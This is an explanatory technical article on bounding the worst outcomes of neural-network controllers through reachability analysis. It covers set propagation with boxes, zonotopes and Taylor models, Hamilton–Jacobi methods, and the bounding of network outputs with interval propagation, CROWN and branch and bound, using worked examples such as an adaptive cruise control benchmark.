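# Bounding the Worst Outcomes an Autonomous Agent Could Reach Before Deployment

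## What does it mean to bound what an agent can reach?

Reachability analysis computes every state a system can get into from a given set of starting conditions. Control engineers and computer scientists use it to check the software that steers cars, flies aircraft or doses insulin. If none of the computed states is dangerous and the mathematical model of the system is right, the system cannot enter a dangerous state. Much recent work concerns neural network controllers. Nobody can review such a controller line by line, so without reachability analysis, a developer who wants assurance before deployment has only test runs to rely on.

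A car following another car illustrates the parts of the problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive cruise control that is a standard test case, or benchmark, for verification tools. Its *state*, the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, contains each car's position, speed and acceleration. The *policy*, or controller, is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Ten times a second, it receives the follower's speed, the distance to the car ahead, the difference between the two speeds and two fixed settings, and outputs an acceleration command. The *plant* is the part of the world the policy acts on, here the two cars and the equations of their motion. In these equations, each car's acceleration moves towards its command with a short lag, and air drag slightly reduces it. The policy and plant running together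 form the *closed loop*, in which each command changes the speed and distance, and these change the next command.

The developer then has to specify what may vary and what counts as failure. In the benchmark, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the follower starts between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Neither car is accelerating. A set of states defined by one interval for each variable is called a *box*. At time zero the lead car begins to brake, with a command of −2 m/s². The gap must stay at or above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the follower's speed for the next 5 seconds, a period called the *horizon*. All states with a smaller gap make up the *unsafe set*. At 30 m/s the required gap is 52 m, and the follower starts at least 79 m behind the lead car.

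Many problems also include a *disturbance*, an influence on the plant that the policy does not control. The cruise control benchmark has none, because the lead car's braking follows a fixed script. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark from the same report, the pilot may respond to most of the network's advisories with any of several accelerations. The full requirement is that the aircraft stay apart whichever acceleration the pilot chooses.

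### The reachable set and the worst outcome

The definitions are simplest when time moves in steps. Let xₜ be the state at step t, π the policy, and wₜ a disturbance from a permitted set W. The plant's update rule f gives the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), wₜ)

The *reachable set* at step t, written Rₜ, contains every state that the loop can be in at that step. It starts as the set of allowed initial states, R₀ = X₀, and grows by one rule:

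Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x), w) : x ∈ Rₜ, w ∈ W }

The reachable set at the next step contains every state that could follow from any state possible now, given the policy's action and any permitted disturbance. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a definition of this form, with a horizon of T steps and an unsafe set that may differ from step to step. The benchmark's cars move in continuous time, so the set must also cover the states they could reach between steps.

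A developer may want a number as well as a yes or no. For that, choose a harm measure h that assigns each state a value, higher meaning worse. The worst outcome H is then the largest value of h over all the reachable sets R₀ to R_T (or the least upper bound, where no largest value exists). For the cruise control a natural choice is the shortfall from the required gap, in metres:

h = (10 + 1.4 × follower's speed) − gap

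The policy is safe exactly when H is zero or less. The value of h at the start can be calculated by hand. In the least favourable start, the lead car is at 90 m and the follower is at 11 m, travelling at 30.2 m/s. The gap is 79 m and the required gap is 52.28 m, so h = −26.72. H therefore cannot be lower than −26.72, whatever the network does afterwards.

In general, nobody can compute the reachable set Rₜ exactly for later steps. Althoff, Frehse and Girard note in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021) that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable. In practice, analysts instead compute an *over-approximation*, a set Oₜ that is certain to contain Rₜ but may also contain states that can never occur. If Oₜ contains no unsafe states at any step, neither does Rₜ.

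### A bound from below and a bound from above

Simulation and over-approximation close in on H from opposite sides. Each simulated run visits states that the loop can actually reach, so the highest value of h seen in any run, call it L, is a lower bound on the worst outcome. The highest value of h over the sets Oₜ, call it U, is an upper bound:

L ≤ H ≤ U

The gap between L and U is the remaining uncertainty about H. More simulation can only raise L, and a tighter over-approximation lowers U. The *conservativeness* of the bound is U − H. A developer cannot measure it directly because H is unknown, but it is at most U − L.

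L can stay far below H for a long time. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system with four modes of operation from 5,000 random starts, and one of the modes occurred in only six runs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would miss the mode about three times in ten. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

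Reachability analysis can cover infinitely many runs in one computation. Oded Maler's tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains this as a change in the order of work. A simulator follows one run to its end and then begins another. Reachability analysis works breadth-first. It computes all the states possible after one step, uses these to compute all the states possible after two, and so on to the horizon. Each step takes much more computation than a step of a single simulation.

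The cruise control's gap requirement takes little time to prove. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved it, three of them in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds. The fourth, immrax, took 0.12 seconds on a slightly different version, in which the network reacts continuously instead of every tenth of a second.

The scenario is also fairly lenient. Under the benchmark's equations, the lead car slows to about 23 m/s in the 5 seconds. Even from the least favourable start, a follower that held its speed would finish with about 15 m to spare, but one that kept commanding +2 m/s² would break the rule by about 17 m. So the proof does rule out a possible failure, in which the network makes a mistake like this somewhere in the box of starting states.

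### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a system safe when that system is unsafe under the stated model. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "don't know" for every question would be sound, and the set of all conceivable states is a valid over-approximation of any set of reachable states. It is harder to stay sound while keeping U low enough to be useful.

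Three verdicts follow, and tools such as the verifier that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, present return them under these names. With the harm measure above, where anything over zero is a failure:

| Verdict | Bounds | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | U ≤ 0 | A proof that no allowed run fails |
| Falsified | L > 0 | A concrete run that fails |
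| Unknown | L ≤ 0 < U | Neither |

A falsification found by simulation can be wrong, because a simulator rounds numbers and approximates the motion between steps. The makers of CORA, one of the four competition tools, first simulate random runs. If a run breaks the requirement, they recompute that run with reachability analysis before reporting a violation.

An "unknown" verdict means that the over-approximation touches the unsafe set, possibly only at states that the real loop never visits. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the system is safe if the over-approximation stays clear of the unsafe set, but failing this check does not show that the system is unsafe. In their experiments on a version of the cruise control that moves in discrete steps, the tool CROWN-Reach was inconclusive, while five others certified the same system. In the competition, CROWN-Reach proved the continuous version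 safe in under 3 seconds.

Another case is a double pendulum, two linked rods that a network is meant to keep within set limits for one second. As Sasaki and colleagues report, CORA returned "unknown" for one of the two controllers after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the same controller safe in 67 seconds by splitting the box of starting states into 225 smaller boxes and bounding each separately. JuliaReach, the remaining competitor, also proved it safe, using 72 boxes and nearly 14 minutes of computing. Because all three tools analyzed the same pendulum and controller, the results differed only because of the quality of the bounds.

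An "unknown" verdict is still not a good sign, because a system with a real flaw gets the same verdict whenever the simulations miss the flaw and the over-approximation is too loose to be conclusive. Chen and Sankaranarayanan compare two settings of an automated insulin controller. The analysis proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours under one setting, but cannot establish that limit under the other. A doctor would have no grounds to call the second setting either dangerous or safe.

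### All cases or a small probability

The guarantee described so far covers every allowed start and every allowed disturbance, regardless of likelihood, so a one-in-a-billion gust counts as much as a common one. Maler's tutorial stresses that the analyst specifies the set of possible disturbances and puts no probability on it.

A large body of work has a weaker goal than bounding what an agent can reach. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), by Anthony Corso and colleagues, separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. When failures are rare, testers often use importance sampling to estimate their probability. They generate dangerous scenarios more often than these would naturally occur, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical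 Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the technique to certify a failure probability for a whole set of starting states.

If 100 million independent runs produce no failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3 in 100 million. That bound may well hold for a system like the one in which random simulation found nothing, even though the system has a run that ends in the unsafe set. Whether that run matters depends on where the disturbances come from. If they come from weather or sensor noise, a very small failure probability may be enough, and estimating it requires no over-approximation. If an adversary looks for the bad case, or conditions differ from those of the tests, the probability was computed for the wrong distribution. A guarantee over all cases avoids that problem as long as the true conditions stay inside the sets that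 the analyst allowed.

### Forward and backward

The analysis can run forward or backward, as *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Michael Everett and colleagues, 2021) explains. Everything above has been forward analysis, which finds the states a system could end in from a given starting set. Backward analysis finds the states from which the system could end in a given set. For the two cars, it would begin with the states in which the gap is too small and return the combinations of speed and distance from which the follower could reach them within 5 seconds.

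Working backward from a target, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish the states that *may* reach it, because at least one disturbance leads there, from those that *must* reach it whatever the disturbance. To prove that a system avoids danger, one over-approximates the set of states that may reach the unsafe set and checks that it contains no allowed starting state. To prove that the system reaches a goal, one under-approximates the set of states that must reach it, so that the computed set can omit some states that are certain to reach the goal but cannot include any that might miss it.

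The two directions suit different uses. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) recommends forward sets for checking a whole system from one specified set of starting states. An agent already in operation can use backward sets to identify which states are still safe. Forward analysis dominates for neural networks, partly because computing sets backward through a network is hard. For example, a common type of artificial neuron outputs zero for every negative input, so an output of zero shows only that the input was not positive.

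### Where the methods came from

The question comes from computer science. In the early 1980s researchers began to develop *model checking*, which explores all the states of a program or digital circuit to see whether any sequence of inputs leads to a forbidden state. The hardware industry now uses it extensively. A circuit has a finite number of states, though possibly a huge one, whereas a car's speed can take any value in an interval. From the early 1990s computer scientists and control theorists worked on *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a heater controlled by a thermostat. According to Althoff and colleagues, the first tools that could handle nontrivial continuous motion appeared in the early 2000s.

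A third ingredient, *interval arithmetic*, comes from numerical analysis and calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If the lead car is somewhere in [90, 110] and the follower is in [10, 11], the gap is between 90 − 11 = 79 and 110 − 10 = 100. If the computer also rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, the true answer stays inside the range. JuliaReach still bases its analysis of the plant on interval arithmetic.

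## How are reachable sets computed when the environment's equations are known?

In the simplest case there is no neural network. The analyst knows the plant's equations, and any command the plant receives is either fixed in advance or limited to a known range. What remains is to push a set of states through equations of motion. The usual approach, *set propagation*, has four steps:

1. Choose a family of sets that a computer can store as a short list of numbers, such as boxes, and enclose the starting states in one of them.
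2. Move the current set forward by a short time, perhaps a hundredth of a second, using the equations or an approximation of them.
3. Add a margin for disturbances and approximation error, so that the new set contains every state the plant could be in.
4. Check the new set against the unsafe set, and repeat from step 2 until the horizon.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves soundness by induction. If the current set contains every reachable state, and no step loses a possible successor, then the next set also contains every reachable state. Overestimation also carries forward, because each step starts with a set that is already too large and adds its own margin. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) calls this build-up of error a major challenge for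 the approach.

For a plant that moves continuously, the set computed at each step covers the whole interval of time.

### Linear equations and the wrapping effect

A system is linear if each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and disturbances, with constant weights. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give the rule for moving a set Oₜ forward by one step in such a system:

Oₜ₊₁ = M Oₜ ⊕ V

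The matrix M maps each state to the state one step later if there is no disturbance. The set V contains everything that disturbances could add during the step. The symbol ⊕ stands for the *Minkowski sum*, the set of all sums of one point from each set. The rule applies M exactly, so most of the looseness comes from how the computer stores the sets.

Boxes need the least storage, two numbers per variable, but M can rotate a set. A rotated box generally no longer has sides parallel to the axes, so two numbers per variable can't describe it exactly. Rotation is common. For example, when a pendulum swings gently, its angle and angular speed, suitably scaled, trace a circle.

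Suppose that M rotates the plane by 45 degrees and that there is no disturbance. Start with the box [−1, 1] by [−1, 1]. After one step the true set is a diamond with corners at distance √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre, along the axes. The smallest box around the diamond is [−1.41, 1.41] by [−1.41, 1.41]. The next step rotates this larger box, corners included, and the new enclosure has a half-width of 2. The half-width grows by a factor of √2 every time:

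| Steps | Half-width of the true set | Half-width of the computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

After eight steps the rotation is complete and the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its original area. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. Shorter steps usually make a simulation more accurate, but they make the wrapping effect worse. Rotating by an angle θ and enclosing the result multiplies the half-width by cos θ + sin θ, so a full turn in steps of one degree multiplies it by about 480.

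### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* avoids the problem for linear systems. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₖ, its *generators*:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ : every αᵢ is between −1 and 1 }

The box in the example is a zonotope with its centre at the origin and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third generator in a new direction would make it a hexagon. The computer applies M by multiplying the centre and each generator by M. It forms a Minkowski sum by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. Both operations are exact, so eight rotations by 45 degrees return the zonotope to the original square.

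If a disturbance can now shift each coordinate by up to 0.1 at every step, the exact reachable set has a half-width of 1.97 after eight steps. The zonotope matches it, while boxes give 19.6.

Zonotopes also take little memory to store. One with 50 generators in ten dimensions can have more than two billion flat faces, yet the computer stores only 51 lists of ten numbers.

However, the list of generators keeps growing. The disturbance in the example adds two generators per step, so the original two become 18. Tools limit the number by replacing the shortest generators with a box that encloses their combined effect, which reintroduces a little wrapping. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, suggest a limit of about 50 generators per state variable.

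Reachable sets are harder to compute when the system switches between equations. If a thermostat turns a heater off at 21 °C, a set of possible temperatures can straddle that threshold. The tool must split the set there and continue each piece under different equations. A zonotope cut by a plane is usually no longer a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose the pieces in new zonotopes. General polytopes (shapes with flat faces) can be cut exactly, but their Minkowski sums take a lot of computation. Chen and Sankaranarayanan conclude that no known representation performs all the necessary operations efficiently.

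### Why nonlinear equations need an error term

Air drag grows with the square of speed, so no single matrix can correctly update every speed in a set. A common remedy is *conservative linearization*, which replaces the drag curve with its tangent at a point near the middle of the set. It then bounds the largest difference between the two anywhere in the set and treats this difference as one more disturbance.

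At 30 m/s, for example, the tangent to v² is 900 + 60(v − 30), and the error is exactly (v − 30)². The error is at most 1 if the speed is between 29 and 31 m/s, but it can reach 100 if the speed is between 20 and 40 m/s. A set ten times as wide therefore has a maximum error a hundred times as large. The error then widens the set further, so a bound that looks reasonable for many steps can suddenly grow very large.

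The tool needs to bound the error over all the states the plant visits during the step, but those states depend on the error. Kochdumper and Althoff's algorithm starts with the previous step's error set, enlarges it slightly and computes the states the plant could visit if the error stayed within that set. It then computes the error over those states. If the result lies inside the assumed set, the assumption was safe. Otherwise the algorithm enlarges the set and tries again. On their benchmarks, this took one to three rounds per step.

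Splitting the set can reduce the error. Halving the range of speeds cuts the error in v² by a factor of four. But halving the range of every variable produces 2ⁿ pieces for n variables, or 1,024 pieces for ten.

### Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

Another weakness of zonotopes is that they are always convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points, so they can't closely fit the bent sets that nonlinear motion produces. A *polynomial zonotope* allows powers and products of the factors αᵢ. For example, the points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1 form a piece of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope can represent this curve exactly, but any zonotope that encloses it must also contain the area between the curve and the line joining its ends.

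Polynomial zonotopes can give tighter bounds than zonotopes because they keep terms that share a factor linked, even when the factor is squared in one of them. Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate this with a system that has one variable and the equation ẋ = −x + x², where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The starting set is [−1, 1], written as x = α, and the step lasts one unit of time. The main part of their calculation gives 0.368α + 0.632α². A zonotope cannot store α², so it replaces α² with a new, independent factor that ranges over the same values, from 0 to 1. The result is [−0.368, 1], but α would have to be −1 in the first term and 0 in the second to reach the lower end, which is impossible. A polynomial zonotope uses the same α in both terms and gives [−0.054, 1].

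This narrower range does not yet bound x, because it ignores how x² changes during the step. The exact solution starting at −1 leads to −0.225. The algorithm adds a margin for that change afterwards, whichever representation it uses.

The older form of polynomial zonotope reserved space for every combination of factors up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that means 30,045,015 generators. The sparse form stores only the combinations that occur, and there may be only one.

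A *Taylor model* uses a similar idea. It encloses a function with a polynomial p and an error interval I, so that the function's value lies in p(x) + I for every x in a given box. If x is the starting state, the model expresses each later state in terms of x, so it also preserves links between variables. Flow\*, the tool that Chen and Sankaranarayanan used for the insulin controller, relies on Taylor models. Its developers warn that the time step, polynomial degree and other settings can enormously affect both its speed and how loose its bounds are.

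| Representation | What the computer stores | Linear step | Nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | An interval for each variable | Usually loose, because of wrapping | Cheap but often very loose |
| Zonotope | A centre and generators | Exact until the tool shortens the list | Convex set plus an error term |
| Polynomial zonotope | Generators with powers of shared factors | Exact until the tool shortens the list | Curved set, with an error term for anything not polynomial |
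| Taylor model | A polynomial and an error interval | Exact for the polynomial, but the interval can wrap | Curved set, with leftover terms in the interval |

A more detailed set representation takes more computation per step but can save time overall. Kochdumper and Althoff tested this on a model of a car's drivetrain with 11 state variables, where the engine torque had to stay at or above 59 newton metres from 1.5 seconds onwards. With zonotopes, they had to split the sets, and the proof took 221 seconds. Sparse polynomial zonotopes needed no splitting and took 15 seconds. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable system that settles into a repeating cycle, zonotopes were faster, taking 9 seconds compared with 17. But without splitting, only sparse polynomial zonotopes gave sets tight enough to prove that the cycle is stable.

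### Fitting the whole set instead of one point

Most tools for nonlinear systems approximate functions with Taylor polynomials. A Taylor polynomial matches a function and its derivatives at one point, so it is accurate near that point but can be very inaccurate further away. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar proposed using Chebyshev polynomials inside polynomial zonotopes instead, which match the function at points spread across the set's whole range.

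The difference between Taylor and Chebyshev approximations matters most for functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that engineers use to blend smoothly from one mode to another. The sigmoid is smooth on the real line, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary numbers ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for x between −π and π. Beyond that range, adding more terms eventually makes the approximation worse. On the range from −4 to 4, the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is off by as much as 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is off by at most 0.00044. If the switch between modes is sharper, the range where the Taylor series converges shrinks in proportion.

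Xie and Alanwar also compared the Taylor and Chebyshev versions on whole systems, keeping the rest of the method the same. In one system, a sigmoid controls how strongly the motion is damped. The state had to stay within set limits for 100 steps and end close to zero. From a wide starting set, the Taylor version could no longer bound the state at around step 21 and returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved that the system met the requirement.

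The gains are smaller in less extreme cases. On three families of plants, the largest starting set that the method could handle grew by 7 to 22%. The two versions give identical results if the equations are polynomials, and they agree to eight significant digits on several standard benchmarks with their published starting sets. Xie and Alanwar attribute much of the remaining looseness to their method boxing its results again at every step, which is the wrapping effect. Their proofs cover motion in discrete steps, so a proof about a continuous plant would need a further margin for the difference.

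### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Set propagation works forward from the starting states. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* usually works backward from failure and does not fix the controller's actions in advance. It finds the states from which the worst disturbance could force a failure, even against the best possible control. The method models this as a two-player game. In Air3D, a standard test problem, one aircraft tries to avoid a collision and the other, acting as the disturbance, tries to cause one.

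*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) sets out the standard formulation. It uses a function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly when the state x is a failure. A natural choice is the distance to the nearest failure, which is like the harm measure h with its sign reversed. The *value function* V(x, t) is the lowest value of l between time t and the horizon for a run that starts at x, when the controller maximizes that value and the disturbance minimizes it. If V is positive, some control strategy avoids failure whatever the disturbance does; otherwise, the disturbance can force a failure.

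A car heading for a wall at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If a slippery road can reduce the braking by up to 3 m/s², the car may need up to 40 m. If l is the distance to the wall and the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, V is 5 m when the car is 45 m away. At 30 m, V is −10 m, so a slippery road can cause a crash, although the car would stop in time on a dry surface.

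To compute V, one starts at the horizon T, where V(x, T) = l(x), and works back in small steps of length Δ:

V(x, t) ≈ min { l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x + Δ f(x, u, d), t + Δ) }

Here u is the control, d is the disturbance and f gives the rate of change of the state. The value now is either the present distance to failure or the value one step later under best play, whichever is lower. As Δ shrinks to zero, this rule becomes a partial differential equation:

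min { ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d), l(x) − V } = 0

The vector ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so the equation also provides a safety controller, which always pushes the state towards higher values of V. If the policy is fixed, the analyst removes the choice of u and lets only the disturbance vary. Lin and colleagues use this version to study fixed controllers that receive inaccurate estimates of the state.

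The set of dangerous states can have any shape, so the analysis avoids the looseness of approximating it with a box or zonotope. But classical solvers store V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables require a million grid points. The cruise control has six variables and would require a trillion points, which at 8 bytes each take up 8 terabytes for a single moment. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, put the practical limit at about five variables. By contrast, *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that the computation required by many set-propagation methods grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Kochdumper and Althoff's method took 6 seconds on a gene-regulation model with 12 variables and 122 seconds on one with 48.

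A grid solution is also not a proof. V often has kinks, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good, and numerical methods lose accuracy there. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) points out that a finer grid reduces the error, but that it is hard to know how fine the grid must be.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

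*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. The training algorithm samples random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce this error, called the *residual*. It doesn't need correct values of V to train on. The computing resources required depend on how complicated the dangerous set is, and not directly on the number of variables. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on a nine-dimensional problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional one with a narrow passage.

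The trained network provides no guarantee on its own, because the residual is never exactly zero everywhere. If the network's estimate of V is too high, it can label a dangerous state as safe. According to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a network that satisfies the equation everywhere except at the kinks overestimates V there, which is a reason to expect this kind of mistake.

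In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) changed the training to favour caution. DeepReach penalizes errors in both directions equally, whereas ConDR pushes the residual a small amount ε to the safe side. They proved that the exact solution of this shifted equation is never above the true V and at most ε times the remaining time below it, but a trained network only approximates that solution. In tests on four systems with 3 to 13 dimensions, ConDR mislabelled fewer dangerous states as safe than DeepReach and another learned method did.

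Lin and Bansal instead correct a network after training. They sample starting states that the network labels safe and simulate the network's own safety controller from each one. If any run fails, they raise the threshold for "safe" to the highest value that the network gave to a failing start, and sample again. They stop when a whole batch passes. The batch size N must satisfy

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

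where ε is here the share of the remaining "safe" set that may still be dangerous, and β is the chance that the samples were misleading. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this means 75,683 runs.

They demonstrated the correction on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle of radius 0.25 m, using a deliberately undertrained network. The threshold rose from zero to 0.37 m, so the corrected set excluded every start from which the network predicted that the car would pass within 0.37 m of the obstacle. The correction is a useful safeguard against a bad network, but up to 0.1% of the states in the corrected set may still lead to failure.

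Solanki and colleagues obtain a guarantee for all cases. They use dReal, an automated solver for logical formulas with nonlinear arithmetic, to search the entire region for a point where the residual exceeds a chosen limit ε₂. If the solver finds one, they train the network further around that point and search again. If it proves that there is none, and the network's error at the horizon T is at most ε₁, then the estimate of V at time t is wrong by at most

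ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

Treating every state with an estimate at or below this number as dangerous gives a sound over-approximation. However, the search takes a lot of computation. The paper's case study has two state variables, position and velocity, and an ordinary grid could easily handle a problem of that size.

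## How are the possible outputs of a neural network bounded?

The methods for bounding the plant's states start from a known range of commands. When the policy is a neural network, the analyst has to compute that range from the network. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, bound the network's outputs over a box of inputs, use the result as the plant's range of commands, bound the plant's next states, and repeat. This section covers only the first step, bounding the network's outputs.

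Most of these networks alternate two operations. An *affine layer* multiplies its input vector z by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, giving Wz + b. An *activation function* then changes each number separately. The most common one is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Without activation functions, the network would be a single affine map, and its exact range would be easy to compute. Each ReLU adds a bend to the function where its neuron switches between inactive and active. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Finding the exact worst case is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

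### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method pushes a box through the network one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each box by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the width of each interval. An affine layer turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b
r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The new box runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it's enough to apply it to the two ends: [l, u] becomes [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

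Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1 before its ReLU, with a in [0, 2] and b in [1, 3]. The range of this value has centre 2 × 1 − 3 × 2 + 1 = −3 and radius 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, so the ReLU's input lies in [−8, 2] and its output in [0, 2]. Bounding a whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

For this one neuron the range is exact. Errors arise when a later layer combines several neurons, because the box no longer records that they depend on the same inputs. The smallest example is

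y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1]

Interval propagation can overestimate the range of a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1]. Here y is the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation bounds each ReLU separately, finds that both range over [0, 1], and adds the two ranges to get [0, 2]. But y could equal 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once. In a deep network, this loss of precision occurs at every layer.

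Gowal and colleagues avoid the loss of precision in the final layer by merging that layer with the property they want to prove. Suppose the two outputs are h and h − 1, with h in [0, 5], and the property is that the first exceeds the second. The separate intervals, [0, 5] and [−1, 4], overlap, so they can't prove the property. Subtracting the second output from the first before computing bounds gives exactly 1, which proves it.

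They also train networks so that the interval bounds are tight. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they let every pixel shift by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The share of test images without a guaranteed correct label fell from 19.32% with the best earlier method to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96% for shifts of up to 8/255. A developer who controls the training can therefore make this low-compute method work much better, although about two thirds of the photographs still had no guarantee.

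### Linear relaxation and CROWN

A *linear relaxation* encloses each activation function between two straight lines. Let l and u be bounds on a ReLU's input. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, its output is zero. In both cases a single line is exact. The neuron is *unstable* if l < 0 < u, and then the lines are

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

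The upper line joins the two ends of the bent graph. For x in [−1, 1], it is (x + 1)/2. The tightest convex enclosure is a triangle, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts with the looser box used by interval propagation. On [−1, 1], the box has an area of 2 and the triangle 0.5. A pair of lines with α = 0 encloses an area of 1, more than the triangle, but the computer has only one lower line to carry through the network.

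CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, combines these lines by working backward from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a linear function of those neurons' inputs. These inputs are themselves an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes that function and repeats the process, layer by layer, until it has

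output ≤ a·x + d, for every x in the input box

Terms that depend on the same input can cancel during the substitution. The method uses the input box only afterwards, to find the maximum of a·x + d. This maximum is a·μ + |a|·r + d, where μ and r are the centre and radius of the box.

In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). Their x terms cancel, so they sum to 1 for every x. The lower lines are α₁x and −α₂x, which sum to (α₁ − α₂)x. If α₁ = α₂, the lower bound is 0 and linear relaxation gives the exact range, [0, 1], but with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the lower bound is only −1.

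The choice of lower slopes therefore matters. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines of a ReLU the same slope. CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron, and Zhang and colleagues report that this improved the certified bounds by up to 26%. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, much as one trains a network. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the optimization stops early or finds poor slopes.

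CROWN also needs l and u for every unstable neuron before drawing the lines. According to Li and colleagues, the tightest way to get them is to treat each neuron in turn as the output and run the same backward procedure from there. Even so, Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They also derived lines for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

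### Branch and bound

Even with the best slopes, a single pass can be too loose. Consider another small network:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½), for x in [−1, 1]

On the interval from −1 to 1, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − ½) stays at 0 until x = 0, climbs to ½ at x = ½ and returns to 0 at x = 1. Replacing ReLU(x) with its upper line and ReLU(x − ½) with a lower line of slope α gives f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − ½). The right-hand side equals 3α at x = −1 and 1 − α at x = 1, and the larger of these two values is the upper bound on f. It is smallest when α = ¼, which gives a bound of 0.75, compared with the true maximum of 0.5.

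*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are inactive and f is exactly 0. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is x, and a slope of ½ for the other gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½, so one split is enough to make the bound exact.

| Method | Range for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Range for ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
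| Linear relaxation, best slopes | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.75] |
| Linear relaxation after a split at x = 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
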